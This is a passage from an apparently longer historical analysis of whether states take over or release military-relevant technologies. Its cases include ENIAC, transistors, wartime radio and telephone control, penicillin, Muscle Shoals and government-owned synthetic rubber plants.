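In naval fire control, being first did not protect the inventors, because the navies could get similar machines from Dreyer and Ford. The inventors' private knowledge even worked against them, because the Admiralty feared depending on one seller and so had a reason to look elsewhere. A firm's expertise can therefore deter the state or provoke it, depending in these cases on whether the state had another supplier.

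The weakness of this explanation is that governments help decide who has the knowledge. The British ministry asked de Havilland to design a jet engine in 1941 and gave it Power Jets' data. IBM and MCI learned to run a national Internet backbone partly because the NSF hired them to do it. By the time the state chose between takeover and release, its earlier contracts had made one option easier. Private expertise in 1994 was partly a result of the 1987 decision to use private operators, so it cannot fully explain why the government chose release.

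The timing is also hard to fix in advance. British interest in jets clearly peaked during the war, but military interest had no comparable peak before the NSF withdrew in 1995. Anyone who picks the date after seeing the outcome can make the theory fit. Atomic energy is evidence against the theory, because private contractors had learned to run the wartime plants, yet Congress gave the new commission ownership of them.

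## Do technologies born for military use end up in state hands?

Most technologies developed for military use have not ended up in state hands, at least in the United States. In his 2006 lecture *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, the economist Vernon Ruttan examined six general-purpose technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the Internet and the space industries. He found that military research and purchasing had shaped all six. He argues that private firms alone would have been slow to develop them, because few investors will wait ten or twenty years for a return that other firms may capture. Yet only nuclear power began under a state monopoly, which Congress later loosened. Private companies build the aircraft, computers and chips and run most of the Internet, while both state agencies and private firms work in space.

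The economic historian Robert Higgs objects in *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth* that Ruttan seems to have picked industries in which he already knew the government had mattered. That weakens any conclusion about economic growth in general, but it matters less here, because finding how often heavy military involvement ends in state ownership requires a list of technologies that had it. The list can't show how often states take over technologies without heavy military involvement. An earlier paper, *The Role of the Public Sector in Technology Development* (Ruttan 2001), offers a hint. It covers agriculture, where federal and state governments have paid for research since the nineteenth century, mostly for civilian reasons, and farming stayed private too.

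### Electronic computers

In August 1942 John Mauchly, who taught at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed an electronic machine to calculate firing tables for artillery. The Army ignored him. It was relying on an electronics group at National Cash Register, an office-machine company, but the Navy took over that group for codebreaking at the end of the year. Flamm (1988), in the chapter *Military Roots*, infers that this loss sent the Army back to Mauchly. The Army signed a contract with the university in 1943, and Mauchly and the engineer J. Presper Eckert had their machine, ENIAC, ready for testing in November 1945. It cost almost $800,000.

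The Army did not try to keep electronic computing for itself. According to Mowery's *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software*, officials at the Army's ballistics laboratory proposed in October 1945 to declassify ENIAC's workings completely as soon as the machine ran properly. Mowery attributes this openness to a belief that the armed forces would need a large industry and research community behind them. ENIAC's designers, Eckert and Mauchly, had kept the patent rights to it. When the University of Pennsylvania pressed them to give up the rights to its successor, EDVAC, they resigned and in 1946 founded a company to sell computers to businesses. The Army's patent lawyers then ruled that EDVAC's main ideas were in the public domain, because a widely circulated report by John von Neumann had already disclosed them.

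The new company soon ran out of money. It charged the aircraft maker Northrop a fixed fee of $100,000 for a small computer that cost $278,000 to build. Early in 1950 Eckert and Mauchly sold the company to Remington Rand, a typewriter manufacturer. Their first commercial machine, UNIVAC, went to the Census Bureau in 1951.

The Navy wanted direct control over its computer builders, but it settled for a private supplier because they would not stay in government. In 1945 it offered civil service posts to its wartime codebreaking engineers, who turned them down. It then asked NCR to go on making the machines, but NCR preferred its old business. Naval officers next helped set up a private firm, Engineering Research Associates (ERA). Seventeen companies and various individuals declined to invest before the founders found a backer with Navy connections. The Navy bent its rules to give the firm contracts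 without competition. Flamm cites an estimate that ERA produced 80% of the dollar value of computers sold in the United States through 1952, the year Remington Rand bought it.

Civilian agencies could also build computers. The National Bureau of Standards finished SEAC, the country's first operational stored-program computer, in 1950, and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory built its own machine soon afterwards. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that the bureau hoped to become the government's center for computing. The bureau lost most of its research money in the mid-1950s, partly because of a dispute over battery additives. The state therefore let an existing public developer decline for reasons that had little to do with computers.

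Government money nevertheless supported the private computer industry through its first fifteen years. The National Research Council estimates that the government provided roughly three-quarters of all computing funding between 1945 and 1960. Mowery reports an estimate that federal funds paid for 59% of the computer research and development of seven leading firms from 1949 to 1959. At IBM, federal contracts covered more than half of all research and development in the 1950s and still about 35% in 1963.

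By IBM's own account, SAGE, the Air Force's computerized air defense network, supplied 80% of the company's computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. According to History of Computer Communications, IBM's head, Thomas Watson Jr., agreed on a handshake with the project's chief engineer to build a factory for SAGE computers before he had a production contract. IBM's dependence on the military faded quickly once businesses began to buy computers. By 1966 federal agencies had no more than 10% of the computers installed in the country.

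### Semiconductors

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in December 1947. Its director, Mervin Kelly, wanted a replacement for the many relays and amplifiers in the telephone network. The military had not paid directly for the invention, although physicists had learned much about the materials from wartime radar research. Managers at Bell Labs still feared that the armed forces would classify it. In June 1948 they gave senior military researchers a private demonstration, partly to find out whether this would happen, and the military did not demand classification.

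Military money came soon afterwards. By 1953 the Defense Department was paying for pilot production lines at five companies, including AT&T, General Electric and RCA. Ruttan estimates that the Army's Signal Corps was funding about half of transistor development at Bell Labs by then, while the National Research Council estimates that the Defense Department funded about 25% of transistor research there over the decade. Both may be right, since Ruttan's figure is for a peak year and includes development.

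The integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip, owed less to research contracts. Jack Kilby built the first one at Texas Instruments in 1958, mostly with the company's own money. Mowery compares the prospect of large military orders to a prize that persuaded the firm to take the risk. Government customers bought every integrated circuit shipped in 1962, but their share fell as commercial demand grew during the 1960s, and by 1978 it was 10%. Brauer (2007), in *Is war necessary for economic growth?*, a critical review of Ruttan's book, therefore describes the military as merely "the most important early adopter" of an industry with civilian roots. That description fits the inventions, but it understates how much the early orders lowered prices for other buyers.

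Falling prices followed from volume. Each doubling of cumulative output cut the cost of early semiconductor devices by 20% to 30%. If *r* is that reduction, the cost of the *N*th unit is

*c(N) = c(1) × (1 − r)^(log₂ N)*

Ten doublings multiply cumulative output about a thousandfold. If unit cost fell by a steady 20% with each doubling, it would end at about 11% of its starting level, and at 30% it would end at about 3%. Military buyers paid the high early prices, and commercial buyers started buying once prices had fallen enough for them.

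The government also used antitrust law against the strongest firms to open the industry to more private competitors. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949, and the 1956 settlement confined the company to telecommunications and made it license its semiconductor patents at nominal rates. A similar settlement that year made IBM license its computer patents.

### Aircraft

The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without military backing. Ruttan dates the Army's first purchase from them to 1907, while Brauer dates the American military's interest to 1908. Brauer adds that German airships had carried some 40,000 passengers by 1914, which suggests that commercial flight did not need military support to get started.

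The state's main contribution between the wars was research. Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, whose engineers tested and improved every American aircraft and engine that saw service in World War II. The committee shared its results with private manufacturers and did not compete with them. According to Ruttan, aircraft is the only manufacturing industry to have had its own government research body.

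During World War II the U.S. government financed much of the aircraft industry's expansion, largely through the leased factories of the Defense Plant Corporation. This came close to a takeover, but the manufacturers kept their own plants, engineers and designs. The arrangement was more like temporary state ownership of buildings and machinery than state direction of aircraft development. The technology itself did not rule out a more extensive takeover, since France had nationalized much of its military aircraft industry in 1936.

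After World War II, Boeing used military work to enter the airliner market. Its engineers doubted that early sales of a jet airliner would cover its development cost. An Air Force contract for a tanker, an aircraft that refuels bombers in flight, solved this problem and led to the Boeing 707. In 1965 Boeing lost to Lockheed in a competition to build a large military transport. The Air Force had no use for Boeing's design, but as a private company Boeing could look for another customer, and it developed the design into the 747.

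### Weapons and their components

The state has two reasons not to take over the makers of components such as transistors. It can control a missile without owning the firm that makes its chips, and that firm can spread its costs over civilian customers, because transistors also go into products such as telephone exchanges. A nuclear bomb has no legitimate customer except the state, and the dangerous step is producing the fissile material itself.

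The distinction between purely military technologies and those with civilian uses explains computers and semiconductors well but aircraft badly. Bombers are weapons, yet private companies build them. Ford Instrument's naval fire-control machines had no civilian use either, and the company stayed private. Synthetic rubber is the opposite exception. It went into tires for every kind of vehicle, yet the federal government owned the wartime plants.

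American gun-making shows how a state can own the production of a weapon without keeping the technology behind it to itself. In 1794 Congress provided for public armories because private contractors had supplied poor guns. The Springfield armory helped develop the manufacture of interchangeable parts, which only the Army could then afford to subsidize. The armories went on making guns, but according to Ruttan (2001), skilled machinists carried these methods from the gun factories to makers of sewing machines, and eventually to Ford's assembly line.

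These cases still support a narrower distinction. States insist on controlling finished weapons, but they can do this as the only buyer, without owning the manufacturer. Ownership becomes more attractive when the state also wants to prevent anyone else from producing a material or weapon, as Congress did with fissionable material in 1946.

### What the first large customer obtained

Procurement gave the armed forces much of the benefit of a state-owned industry, most obviously influence over design. When the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratory at Livermore invited bids for a supercomputer in 1955, it required transistors in place of vacuum tubes, and the manufacturers had to learn to use them. The Defense Department later required computers it bought for general use to support a common programming language, COBOL. Because the department bought so much software, the language spread to commercial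 users.

The military also secured its supply without owning factories. A production problem or bankruptcy at a sole manufacturer could hold up a whole weapon system, so the Defense Department required chip suppliers, as a condition of sale, to arrange a "second source," another American company able to make an identical part. Suppliers had to share designs and enough production knowledge for the copy to work. The British Admiralty had also feared dependence on its suppliers, Pollen and Isherwood, but had responded by turning to a rival design.

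Buying products also meant the state did not have to choose the best developer in advance. In 1959 new firms such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received only 22% of federal semiconductor research contracts but made 63% of the industry's sales. A state monopoly built around the established firms that officials favored in the early 1950s would probably have missed the new ones. The National Academies' *Science, Technology, and Innovation in the United States* similarly concludes that demand from weapons programs probably did more for microelectronics and computers than direct research support.

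The state does not gain lasting control of a technology by being its customer. In 1980 the Defense Department started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit program because military chips had fallen behind commercial ones. It planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years, but the program took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives. Mowery blames the government's small share of a market that commercial products by then dominated. The department also tried to repeat the success of COBOL with a new programming language, Ada, but it failed to attract commercial developers. A state that owned the firms could have ordered their engineers to follow military priorities, though it would also have had to pay to keep up with the civilian market.

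### Were these industries private only in name?

Some writers take the large federal share of early funding as evidence that the state was the real developer. Nintil's *Is war necessary for economic growth?* quotes the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who reads Ruttan as showing that large-scale government investment drove almost every general-purpose technology of the last century. On this reading, computers and semiconductors look like state takeovers in all but legal form, at least until about 1960.

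There is strong financial evidence that the government had influence over private firms. A company that got 80% of its computing revenue from one air defense project could hardly ignore the Air Force. The government also restricted which markets some firms could enter, as when the 1956 settlement kept AT&T out of the commercial chip market.

But release depends on who directs a technology as well as who pays for it, and the claim is weaker on direction. Firms and engineers could refuse the state, as NCR and the Navy's codebreakers did. They could also seek other customers. When IBM planned its 650 computer in the early 1950s, it expected to sell 250 machines, 50 of them to the federal government. It sold 1,800, mostly because businesses wanted them. Federal orders helped persuade IBM to start, but did not determine what the company became.

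Agencies within the state also had different aims as customers. In 1944 the Navy hired the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop a flight simulator. The engineers decided that they needed a fast digital computer, Whirlwind, and gradually lost interest in the simulator. By 1949 their funding request would have taken roughly 80% of the Navy research office's mathematics budget, and the Navy began to cut its support. After the first Soviet atomic test, the Air Force wanted computers for air defense, and in fiscal year 1951 it provided about $600,000 of the more than $900,000 that the project spent. The engineers were not simply carrying out state orders, since they could change the project's purpose and then find another sponsor.

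The counterclaim is more convincing for military aircraft, where the Pentagon is still the dominant buyer. In 1993 it stopped trying to preserve competition among makers of similar weapons, and by 1996 mergers had reduced the number of defense contractors with sales above $1 billion from fifteen to four. Ruttan attributes the mergers to this policy change. Private shareholders still own these companies, but their main customer's decisions can reshape the industry. Computer and chip makers stopped depending on the Pentagon in this way when civilian sales overtook military ones.

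## Does war bring takeover, and does the takeover last?

War makes takeover more likely, but most wartime takeovers end within a few years. States took over 35% of wartime innovations and 19% of peacetime ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Individual cases are more informative, because officials sometimes asked Congress for the same power before, during and after a war.

### The Navy and radio

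Before broadcasting, radio mostly carried telegraph messages between ships and the shore and across oceans. By 1912 the only important American company still operating it was the British-owned Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America. In December 1916 the Navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years and to license no new ones (Howeth 1963, *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*). In *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress*, he argued that the power to take over stations once war broke out was not enough. Radio companies and engineers replied that government competition would discourage invention. A House committee held hearings in January 1917 and let the bill die.

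War gave the Navy much of what Congress had withheld. On April 6, 1917, the day the United States declared war on Germany, President Wilson signed *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), which put the stations the Navy needed under its control and allowed it to close the others. Wilson did not need a new law because the Radio Act of 1912 had already made every station license subject to government use or closure in "time of war or public peril or disaster," with just compensation to the owners.

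The Navy absorbed more than fifty commercial stations and closed the rest, and amateurs had to lower their antennas and seal their equipment, according to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013). The Navy also broke a deadlock among companies that held patents on vacuum tubes, none of which could build the best equipment without infringing another's patents. Franklin Roosevelt promised to cover the manufacturers' liability, as he did for Ford Instrument, and Congress later made the government the only party that a patent owner could sue over such work.

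Daniels then used the war to buy stations that the Navy had controlled only temporarily. The Navy's purchase of the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and Marconi's coastal stations raised its total from 58 to 111. By December 1918 it owned all but sixteen of the country's commercial shore stations, according to the New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918). Its ownership would continue after the war, when its authority over other people's stations would lapse.

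The purchases damaged Daniels's campaign for a permanent monopoly. At new hearings that month, a congressman accused him of using public money to do what the committee had refused to approve. Radio companies opposed the bill, other federal departments wanted radio for themselves, and the Republicans had just won control of the next Congress. The committee unanimously shelved the bill on January 16, 1919, and Congress later forbade further purchases. In July, Wilson approved returning the stations on March 1, 1920.

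The Navy still did not want to return the industry to a British-controlled company. Marconi was trying to buy exclusive use of General Electric's Alexanderson alternator, the best machine for sending signals across the ocean. In April 1919 two naval officers persuaded General Electric's directors to break off the sale, and the company agreed to create an American operator instead. Howeth (1963), in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*, describes a draft charter under which the Navy would have urged Congress to grant the new company a monopoly. Daniels hesitated to sign it, partly because he still preferred government ownership, so General Electric went ahead without it.

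General Electric bought out the British shareholders, and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on October 17, 1919. Its directors and officers had to be American citizens, foreigners could vote no more than 20% of its stock, and a naval officer attended board meetings. RCA counts as release because private shareholders owned and directed it, but it still gave the Navy what it had most wanted from a takeover, an end to British control.

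### The Post Office and the telephone

Postmaster General Albert Burleson had wanted the government to own the telephone and telegraph systems since 1913. In 1914 he sent the Senate a report of nearly 150 pages supporting the idea, but Congress did not act on it. In January 1918, nine months into the war, a representative introduced a bill for permanent government operation of the telephone system, which died in committee. That summer, with telegraph operators threatening to strike, the same representative sponsored a bill for temporary operation. Congress passed it on July 16, less than three weeks after its introduction.

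Wilson issued the proclamation on July 22 (President of the United States, 1918), and Burleson took control at midnight on July 31. Wilson was to decide how much each company should receive. A company that thought the sum too low could take 75% of it at once and sue for more. Existing owners, managers and employees kept running the systems under Burleson's orders, and the companies could still pay their regular dividends.

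Subscribers noticed the change mainly in their bills. Long-distance rates rose by about 20% in January 1919, and Burleson added charges for installing and moving telephones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office*. State regulators went to court to stop him. In *Burleson v. Dempcy* (1919), for example, Illinois officials tried to block his telegraph rates. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld federal control, but the increases remained unpopular.

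Burleson also encouraged competing telephone companies to merge. AT&T had promised in 1913 to stop buying its direct competitors, and Janson and Yoo conclude that this promise slowed consolidation more than most historians believe. They hold Burleson largely responsible for AT&T's return to monopoly. If they are right, a year of public control affected the industry's structure for longer than it affected its ownership.

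On April 28, 1919, Burleson announced that he would recommend returning the telephone and telegraph systems as soon as Congress passed laws to protect them, according to the newspaper report *Relinquish Control of Wires*. He complained that court injunctions in eighteen states had kept the systems from covering their costs. In July, Congress passed a law ending federal control, which had lasted exactly a year. The U.S. Post Office Department's *Government control and operation of telegraph, telephone and marine cable systems* (1921) covers that period.

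Janson and Yoo attribute the return partly to the unpopular rates and partly to the difficulty of running a fast-changing industry that needed heavy investment. The historians John and Laborie add that the Army Signal Corps's wartime telephone project, which relied on engineers from AT&T's Bell System, helped discredit government ownership at home.

### Powers that expire

In these two cases, war created reasons for government control, such as naval communications and the threatened telegraph strike, and gave officials legal powers they could not get in peacetime. The second effect is easier to see, because the aims of Daniels and Burleson hardly changed. Daniels failed in January 1917, took the stations in April, and failed again in January 1919. Congress was cautious even during the war, rejecting permanent control of the telephone and accepting only temporary control six months later.

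The telephone takeover ended about two years before its legal deadline. The 1918 resolution allowed control until the president proclaimed a ratified peace treaty, and because the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, the United States did not make peace with Germany until 1921. Wilson also returned the railroads before his authority over them ran out.

The deadline favored private owners because they would get their property back unless supporters of public ownership persuaded Congress to pass a new law.

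| Takeover | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, First World War | December 1917 | March 1920 | 2 years, 2 months |
| Radio | April 1917 | March 1920 | 2 years, 11 months |
| Telephone and telegraph | August 1918 | July 1919 | 1 year |
| North American Aviation | June 1941 | July 1941 | 23 days |
| General Aniline & Film | 1942 | 1965 | About 23 years |

The government kept General Aniline & Film longest because it had taken the shares themselves from German owners and had no obligation to return them after the war. The Navy's role in radio also continued after the takeover ended in March 1920. It still owned most of the coastal stations, and some places had no adequate private service, so Congress let it carry commercial messages there for two years, extended the permission twice and made it permanent in 1927.

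The takeover of atomic energy also began in a war, and it is the clearest lasting one among the sixteen cases. The Army's wartime bomb project already owned its main plants, so there was no private owner to return them to. In 1946 Congress passed the kind of law Daniels and Burleson had wanted, a peacetime monopoly with no expiry date. Plants the state builds for itself stay public until it decides to sell them. But wartime seizure of a private industry seems to last only as long as the emergency, unless the state buys the assets or Congress legislates again.

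### Why penicillin stayed private

Penicillin was as urgent as radio had been, yet the U.S. government never tried to own its production. Alexander Fleming noticed in London in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, and a team at Oxford under Howard Florey purified enough penicillin to treat a few patients in 1941. British drug companies had little capacity to spare, so Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the mold to the United States that summer and asked for help.

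A Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, got more penicillin by feeding the mold corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch. It also worked on growing the mold throughout a deep tank instead of only on the surface of shallow vessels. Drug and chemical companies, including Merck, Squibb and Pfizer, turned these methods into an industrial process. Pfizer already made citric acid by fermentation, so its engineers knew how to keep large quantities of mold alive.

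The War Production Board, which directed American industry during World War II, took charge of expanding penicillin production in 1943. It chose about twenty companies and helped them get scarce equipment. The government paid for some of the plants and let companies write off the cost of others quickly against their taxes. It also decided who got the drug, giving the armed forces priority. Restrictions on civilian sales ended in March 1945, and after the war the companies that had operated the federal plants could buy them.

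The state therefore controlled the distribution of penicillin much more tightly than its production. That suited the aim of making as much as possible. Extra producers helped, because twenty plants could work independently and one might find a better method. By contrast, radio stations interfered with one another, and telegraph and telephone lines had to work as connected networks, so there was at least a practical argument for putting each of them under one operator.

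Another difference was that no federal department had spent years trying to become a drug manufacturer. The Navy and the Post Office both had plans for ownership before 1917, and the war gave them a chance to act. The telephone takeover in particular is hard to explain without Burleson's ambitions. Janson and Yoo point out that the railroads were close to collapse in 1917, but the telephone system was not.

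The companies' willingness to make penicillin may have mattered most. They could expect a large civilian market after the war, and the government shared the cost of reaching it. If they had refused, federal officials would have had a motive for takeover. It is impossible to tell from one drug how much each of these conditions contributed.

### Contracts and seizures after 1940

Penicillin fits a common view that the whole American war effort ran on contracts rather than seizure. The Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay that proposes a similar partnership for AI, points out that Roosevelt put business executives in senior positions at the War Production Board rather than nationalizing Detroit's factories or ordering the Army to seize General Motors. Companies made weapons under government contracts and kept control of their operations. The United States built more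 than 190,000 aircraft in less than four years. The board closed in November 1945.

Roosevelt did seize plants several dozen times, though. In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, he sent troops to end a strike at North American Aviation's aircraft factory in California. In April 1942 the Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical, which had fallen badly behind on its orders, changed its management and returned it after about a month. A 1940 law also let the president take over a plant whose owner refused a defense order.

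Most of the plant seizures were responses to labor disputes. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 gave the president explicit power to seize plants for this purpose, but he had to return each one within sixty days of restoring normal production. The power was to expire within six months of the end of hostilities. Officials usually kept the existing managers and did not try to change what a factory made. The seizures interrupted private control of particular firms but did not transfer any major technology to the state.

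The record therefore supports the essay's claim about seizure. But a company negotiating a contract knew that the government could take its plant, so the number of seizures may understate the threat's influence.

The essay is less convincing if read as claiming that private firms owned the war industries. It acknowledges that the government financed facilities that contractors then operated, and many of the newest factories belonged to the Defense Plant Corporation. The federal government also owned the atomic bomb project and nearly all synthetic rubber plants. During the Second World War, it acquired far more industry by building new plants than by seizing existing ones.

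A state at war that has the legal authority to take over a technology does not always do so, even if it has taken over that technology before. The U.S. government's 1918 power over telephone and telegraph lines had lapsed, and Congress granted a new one in early 1942. Roosevelt still left the telephone network and the domestic broadcasters in private hands. By then AT&T ran most of the telephone system as a single network, so federal control would probably have added little coordination.

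### Does a cold war work like a war?

During the Cold War, the American government's spending resembled that of wartime, but it took over much less. Federal money rose from less than 20% of American research and development spending in the 1930s to half or more after 1945, while industry and universities did most of the work, according to the National Academies. Computers and semiconductors developed under this system and stayed private.

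Congress extended some war powers to periods of rivalry. Truman (1951) issued an order in December under a law that let the president close or take control of radio stations after proclaiming a "threat of war" or another national emergency. The power is still in federal law. Unlike the 1918 power, it has no expiry date, but no president has used it to nationalize the radio industry.

Truman had no such law for other industries. When he seized the steel mills during the Korean War, he relied on his general powers as president. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in June 1952, and the companies got their mills back. His case would presumably have been even weaker in an intense rivalry without fighting.

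Rivalry may do more to preserve a takeover than to start one. After 1945 the United States faced the Soviet Union, and the government's atomic monopoly survived. After 1918 it had no comparable enemy to justify keeping radio and the telephone. But the federal government sold its synthetic rubber plants to private companies in 1955, during the Cold War, so rivalry alone cannot explain why it kept the atomic monopoly and sold the plants.

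## Does the state take over what private capital will not fund?

The cost of the wartime rubber plants, hundreds of millions of dollars, may be another reason why the federal government owned them and later sold them. But a high cost alone gives a government little reason to own something. Private investors paid for the national telephone network and are now paying for AI data centers because they expect customers to repay them. In the 28% calculation, the government controlled 38% of high-cost innovations and 24% of cheaper ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

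The argument for takeover is stronger when the state needs a technology that investors refuse to fund. Let *C* be the cost of building it, *R* the revenue a private firm can expect after allowing for risk, and *S* the benefit to national security, which no customer pays for. A firm builds only if *R* is at least *C*, but the country as a whole gains if *R + S* is at least *C*. The state therefore has a reason to step in when

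*R < C ≤ R + S*

The state could step in without taking ownership, by paying the missing *C − R* as a subsidy or by raising *R* with a promise to buy the output. The U.S. government nevertheless chose ownership for nitrates in the First World War and for synthetic rubber in the Second.

### Muscle Shoals

In 1916 German submarines threatened American supplies of Chilean nitrates, and nitrogen fixation offered a domestic substitute. The National Defense Act, which President Wilson signed on June 3, called for a facility to make nitrates for munitions in wartime and fertilizer in peacetime, according to Schlager Group's *Tennessee Valley Authority Act*. Wilson chose Muscle Shoals, a stretch of rapids on the Tennessee River in Alabama, where a dam could supply the electricity.

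The Army built two plants at Muscle Shoals. The first cost $12.9 million and used the Haber process, which combines nitrogen with hydrogen under pressure. The second cost $67.6 million and used the cyanamid process, which combines nitrogen with a compound of calcium and carbon. The war ended before either could do much for the armed forces, and the Army later estimated that the first plant needed another $4 million of changes before it would work. By July 1921 the government had spent $106.2 million on the whole site, including an unfinished dam. These figures come from the House Committee on Military Affairs' *Digest of the Statements Made on Muscle Shoals Propositions at the Hearings* (1922).

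Congress put the property up for sale in 1920, and the carmaker Henry Ford offered $5 million for the nitrate plants, a quarry, a steam power station and transmission lines, which together had cost about $85 million. He also proposed to lease the dams for about a century and pay 4% a year on what the government still had to spend on them. The TVA, the federal agency that eventually inherited the site, compares his $5 million with the whole project's cost of $130 million, which is a little unfair to Ford because the $5 million did not cover the dams.

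Ford's offer was still very low. John Weeks, the secretary of war, told the House Committee on Military Affairs that the property was worth $8.8 million as scrap, and the Army's chief of ordnance thought it could sell for $16.3 million. The government would also have had to spend another $40 million to $50 million and would have received almost no interest on that money for the first six years. In return, Ford would have kept the second plant ready for war. The chief of ordnance calculated that this readiness would cost the country $11 million, roughly the difference between Ford's price and his own valuation. He estimated that the Army could keep the plant idle but usable for 20 years for about $4 million, though Ford was offering to keep it ready for a century.

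Neither Ford nor the government was confident that the fertilizer would be profitable. Ford at first said he would stop making it if he could not make a profit, and Weeks doubted that Ford's engineers knew whether they could. The Army expected to lose $2.9 million over six years if it ran the plant itself. The electricity was easier to sell, since the Alabama Power Company was already leasing the site's power stations. Private capital was therefore willing to pay for the government's power stations at Muscle Shoals, but not for the plant that had justified the project.

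Congress argued about the site for about 15 years, as Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tennessee Valley Authority in Alabama* recounts. Senator George Norris of Nebraska opposed Ford and other private buyers because he wanted the government to develop the region's natural resources as a single system. The encyclopedia entry *Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA)* says the site stayed public because nobody made an acceptable offer and because Norris and his allies in Congress resisted a sale. Either reason alone might have been enough. The dam began generating power in September 1925, and Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933. The government had originally taken on the site to secure explosives, but kept it largely to produce electricity and develop the region.

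### Synthetic rubber before Pearl Harbor

The rubber program began with companies asking for public money. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights to Buna S, a synthetic rubber suitable for tires that the German chemical company I. G. Farben had developed. According to Solo's *Synthetic Rubber* (1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, Standard asked the Army and Navy Munitions Board in late 1939 for a subsidy or a guaranteed market. The board offered neither. Standard then proposed a joint company with the tire makers, in which it would own 51%. It dropped the plan after three months, ostensibly because the joint company might not survive an antitrust suit. Solo considers that plan the only real prospect of a privately developed industry.

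After France fell in 1940, a federal defense committee recommended building plants able to make 100,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. The country was using about 650,000 tons of rubber a year, nearly all of it natural. Jesse Jones, who ran federal lending through the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), cut the target to 40,000 tons. The government was to pay 75% of the direct cost and private companies 25%. The companies submitted building plans by January 1941, but Jones let the matter drop. The RFC revived the plan in May, as Germany advanced in the Mediterranean, but now the government would pay for and own every plant, and private companies would run them.

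The companies seem to have been ready to pay a quarter of the cost, and they pressed for action while federal officials hesitated. But they would not build an industry without public support, because natural rubber was cheaper and its price might fall further. It is therefore too simple to say that private capital refused.

### What the government got for its money

Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber. The government quickly expanded its plans for synthetic rubber to more than 700,000 tons a year. A committee under the financier Bernard Baruch, which reviewed the program that summer, put the investment at more than $600 million and asked for more capacity.

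The committee had called for 596,000 tons of synthetic rubber of all kinds in 1943, the year it considered critical, but the plants made only 217,235. They caught up later. Output of butadiene, the main ingredient of Buna S, rose from 157,435 short tons in 1943 to 557,605 in 1944 and 575,482 in 1945. By Solo's conversion, the 1945 output was enough for about 725,000 long tons of rubber, nearly as much as the country had used in 1941.

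Solo judges the program a failure by its own objectives. He thinks the country escaped the consequences only because the Allies postponed the invasion of France until 1944. He considers the choice of process the main error. Most of the planned butadiene plants used petroleum, and they competed with aviation fuel for materials, equipment and skilled workers. Plants that made butadiene from alcohol were simpler and produced more than four-fifths of the butadiene made in 1943. The companies that shaped the program had judged processes on technical and commercial soundness, and the government had too few experts of its own to ask which would be ready soonest.

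His criticism is fair as a judgment on war planning, but he also recognizes that the companies' choice had a benefit. Petroleum became the cheaper source once demand for aviation fuel fell, and plants designed with the peacetime market in mind were easier to sell than plants designed only for the emergency would have been.

### Government-owned, contractor-operated plants

The rubber plants are a clear example of government-owned, contractor-operated plants, an arrangement in which the state bears almost all the financial risk. The government paid for the plants and, through the RFC's subsidiary Rubber Reserve, covered the operating costs and paid the contractor a fee for each pound produced. A contractor could hardly lose money, but it earned no more per pound by cutting costs.

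The contractor holds the working knowledge. Tire, oil and chemical companies designed the rubber plants, staffed them and installed their own processes. The Baruch committee found that the government was relying on one part-time technical adviser and on committees drawn from the industry. The state legally owned the industry but would have struggled to run the plants without the companies.

A patent pool let the contractors start quickly, without first settling each patent claim. Companies agreed to share patents and technical information, and the government paid a fixed royalty for the shared processes. The agreements also capped what the government might owe. After the war, companies pressed to end the pool, presumably because each wanted a stronger private position before the plants went on sale. Congress ended the agreement covering Buna S in 1946, and the last of the others ended in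 1952.

This arrangement makes a later sale easier because the state has no large workforce to transfer, and the contractor is an obvious buyer. But the buyer must still want the plant. In 1946 a federal committee planned to sell the whole rubber industry and found too few buyers for the main plants. Private chemical companies did buy four of the five plants making styrene, which was the other ingredient of Buna S and had many other uses. Du Pont bought the plant that made neoprene, a specialty rubber.

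By 1953 the commercial market for synthetic rubber had grown, and Congress passed a law to dispose of the remaining plants. In January 1955 a commission recommended selling plants with a capacity of 689,600 tons of Buna S and 90,000 tons of butyl, a rubber that Standard had developed. The commission estimated that the price covered about 99% of the plants' replacement cost, after allowing for wear and obsolescence.

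The arrangement also discouraged competing buyers. Only one of the Buna S plants attracted more than one bid, and the sole bidder for each of the others was the company or companies that had operated it. Former operators or their affiliates also won seven of the eight butadiene plants. Standard claimed 163 patents on butyl rubber alone, and an outsider could not tell how much it would owe after buying a plant. Solo cannot rule out an understanding among the bidders but offers no direct evidence of one. The patents and the operators' experience may be enough to explain the pattern.

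Contractors had less success at Muscle Shoals. The Air Nitrates Corporation claimed an option to buy the second nitrate plant, and the Alabama Power Company had a similar option on a power station. The Army's lawyers called both options void because only Congress could dispose of federal property, so neither company could buy unless Congress agreed to sell.

### Did state ownership slow research?

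By 1952 the government had spent $40.9 million on research into synthetic rubber, about $24.4 million of it at private companies. Solo credits this program with little, and traces the two major postwar improvements to companies that had no government research contracts when they did the work.

One was cold rubber, a tougher Buna S that forms at low temperature. The tire maker Goodrich told Solo that it had known of the method before the war and had put nine patents on it into the pool. But Goodrich had a government research contract, so it could not profit from further improvements to Buna S and did not pursue them. Phillips Petroleum, which had no such contract, read reports of German work on the method, developed it into a working process and arranged tests of the rubber.

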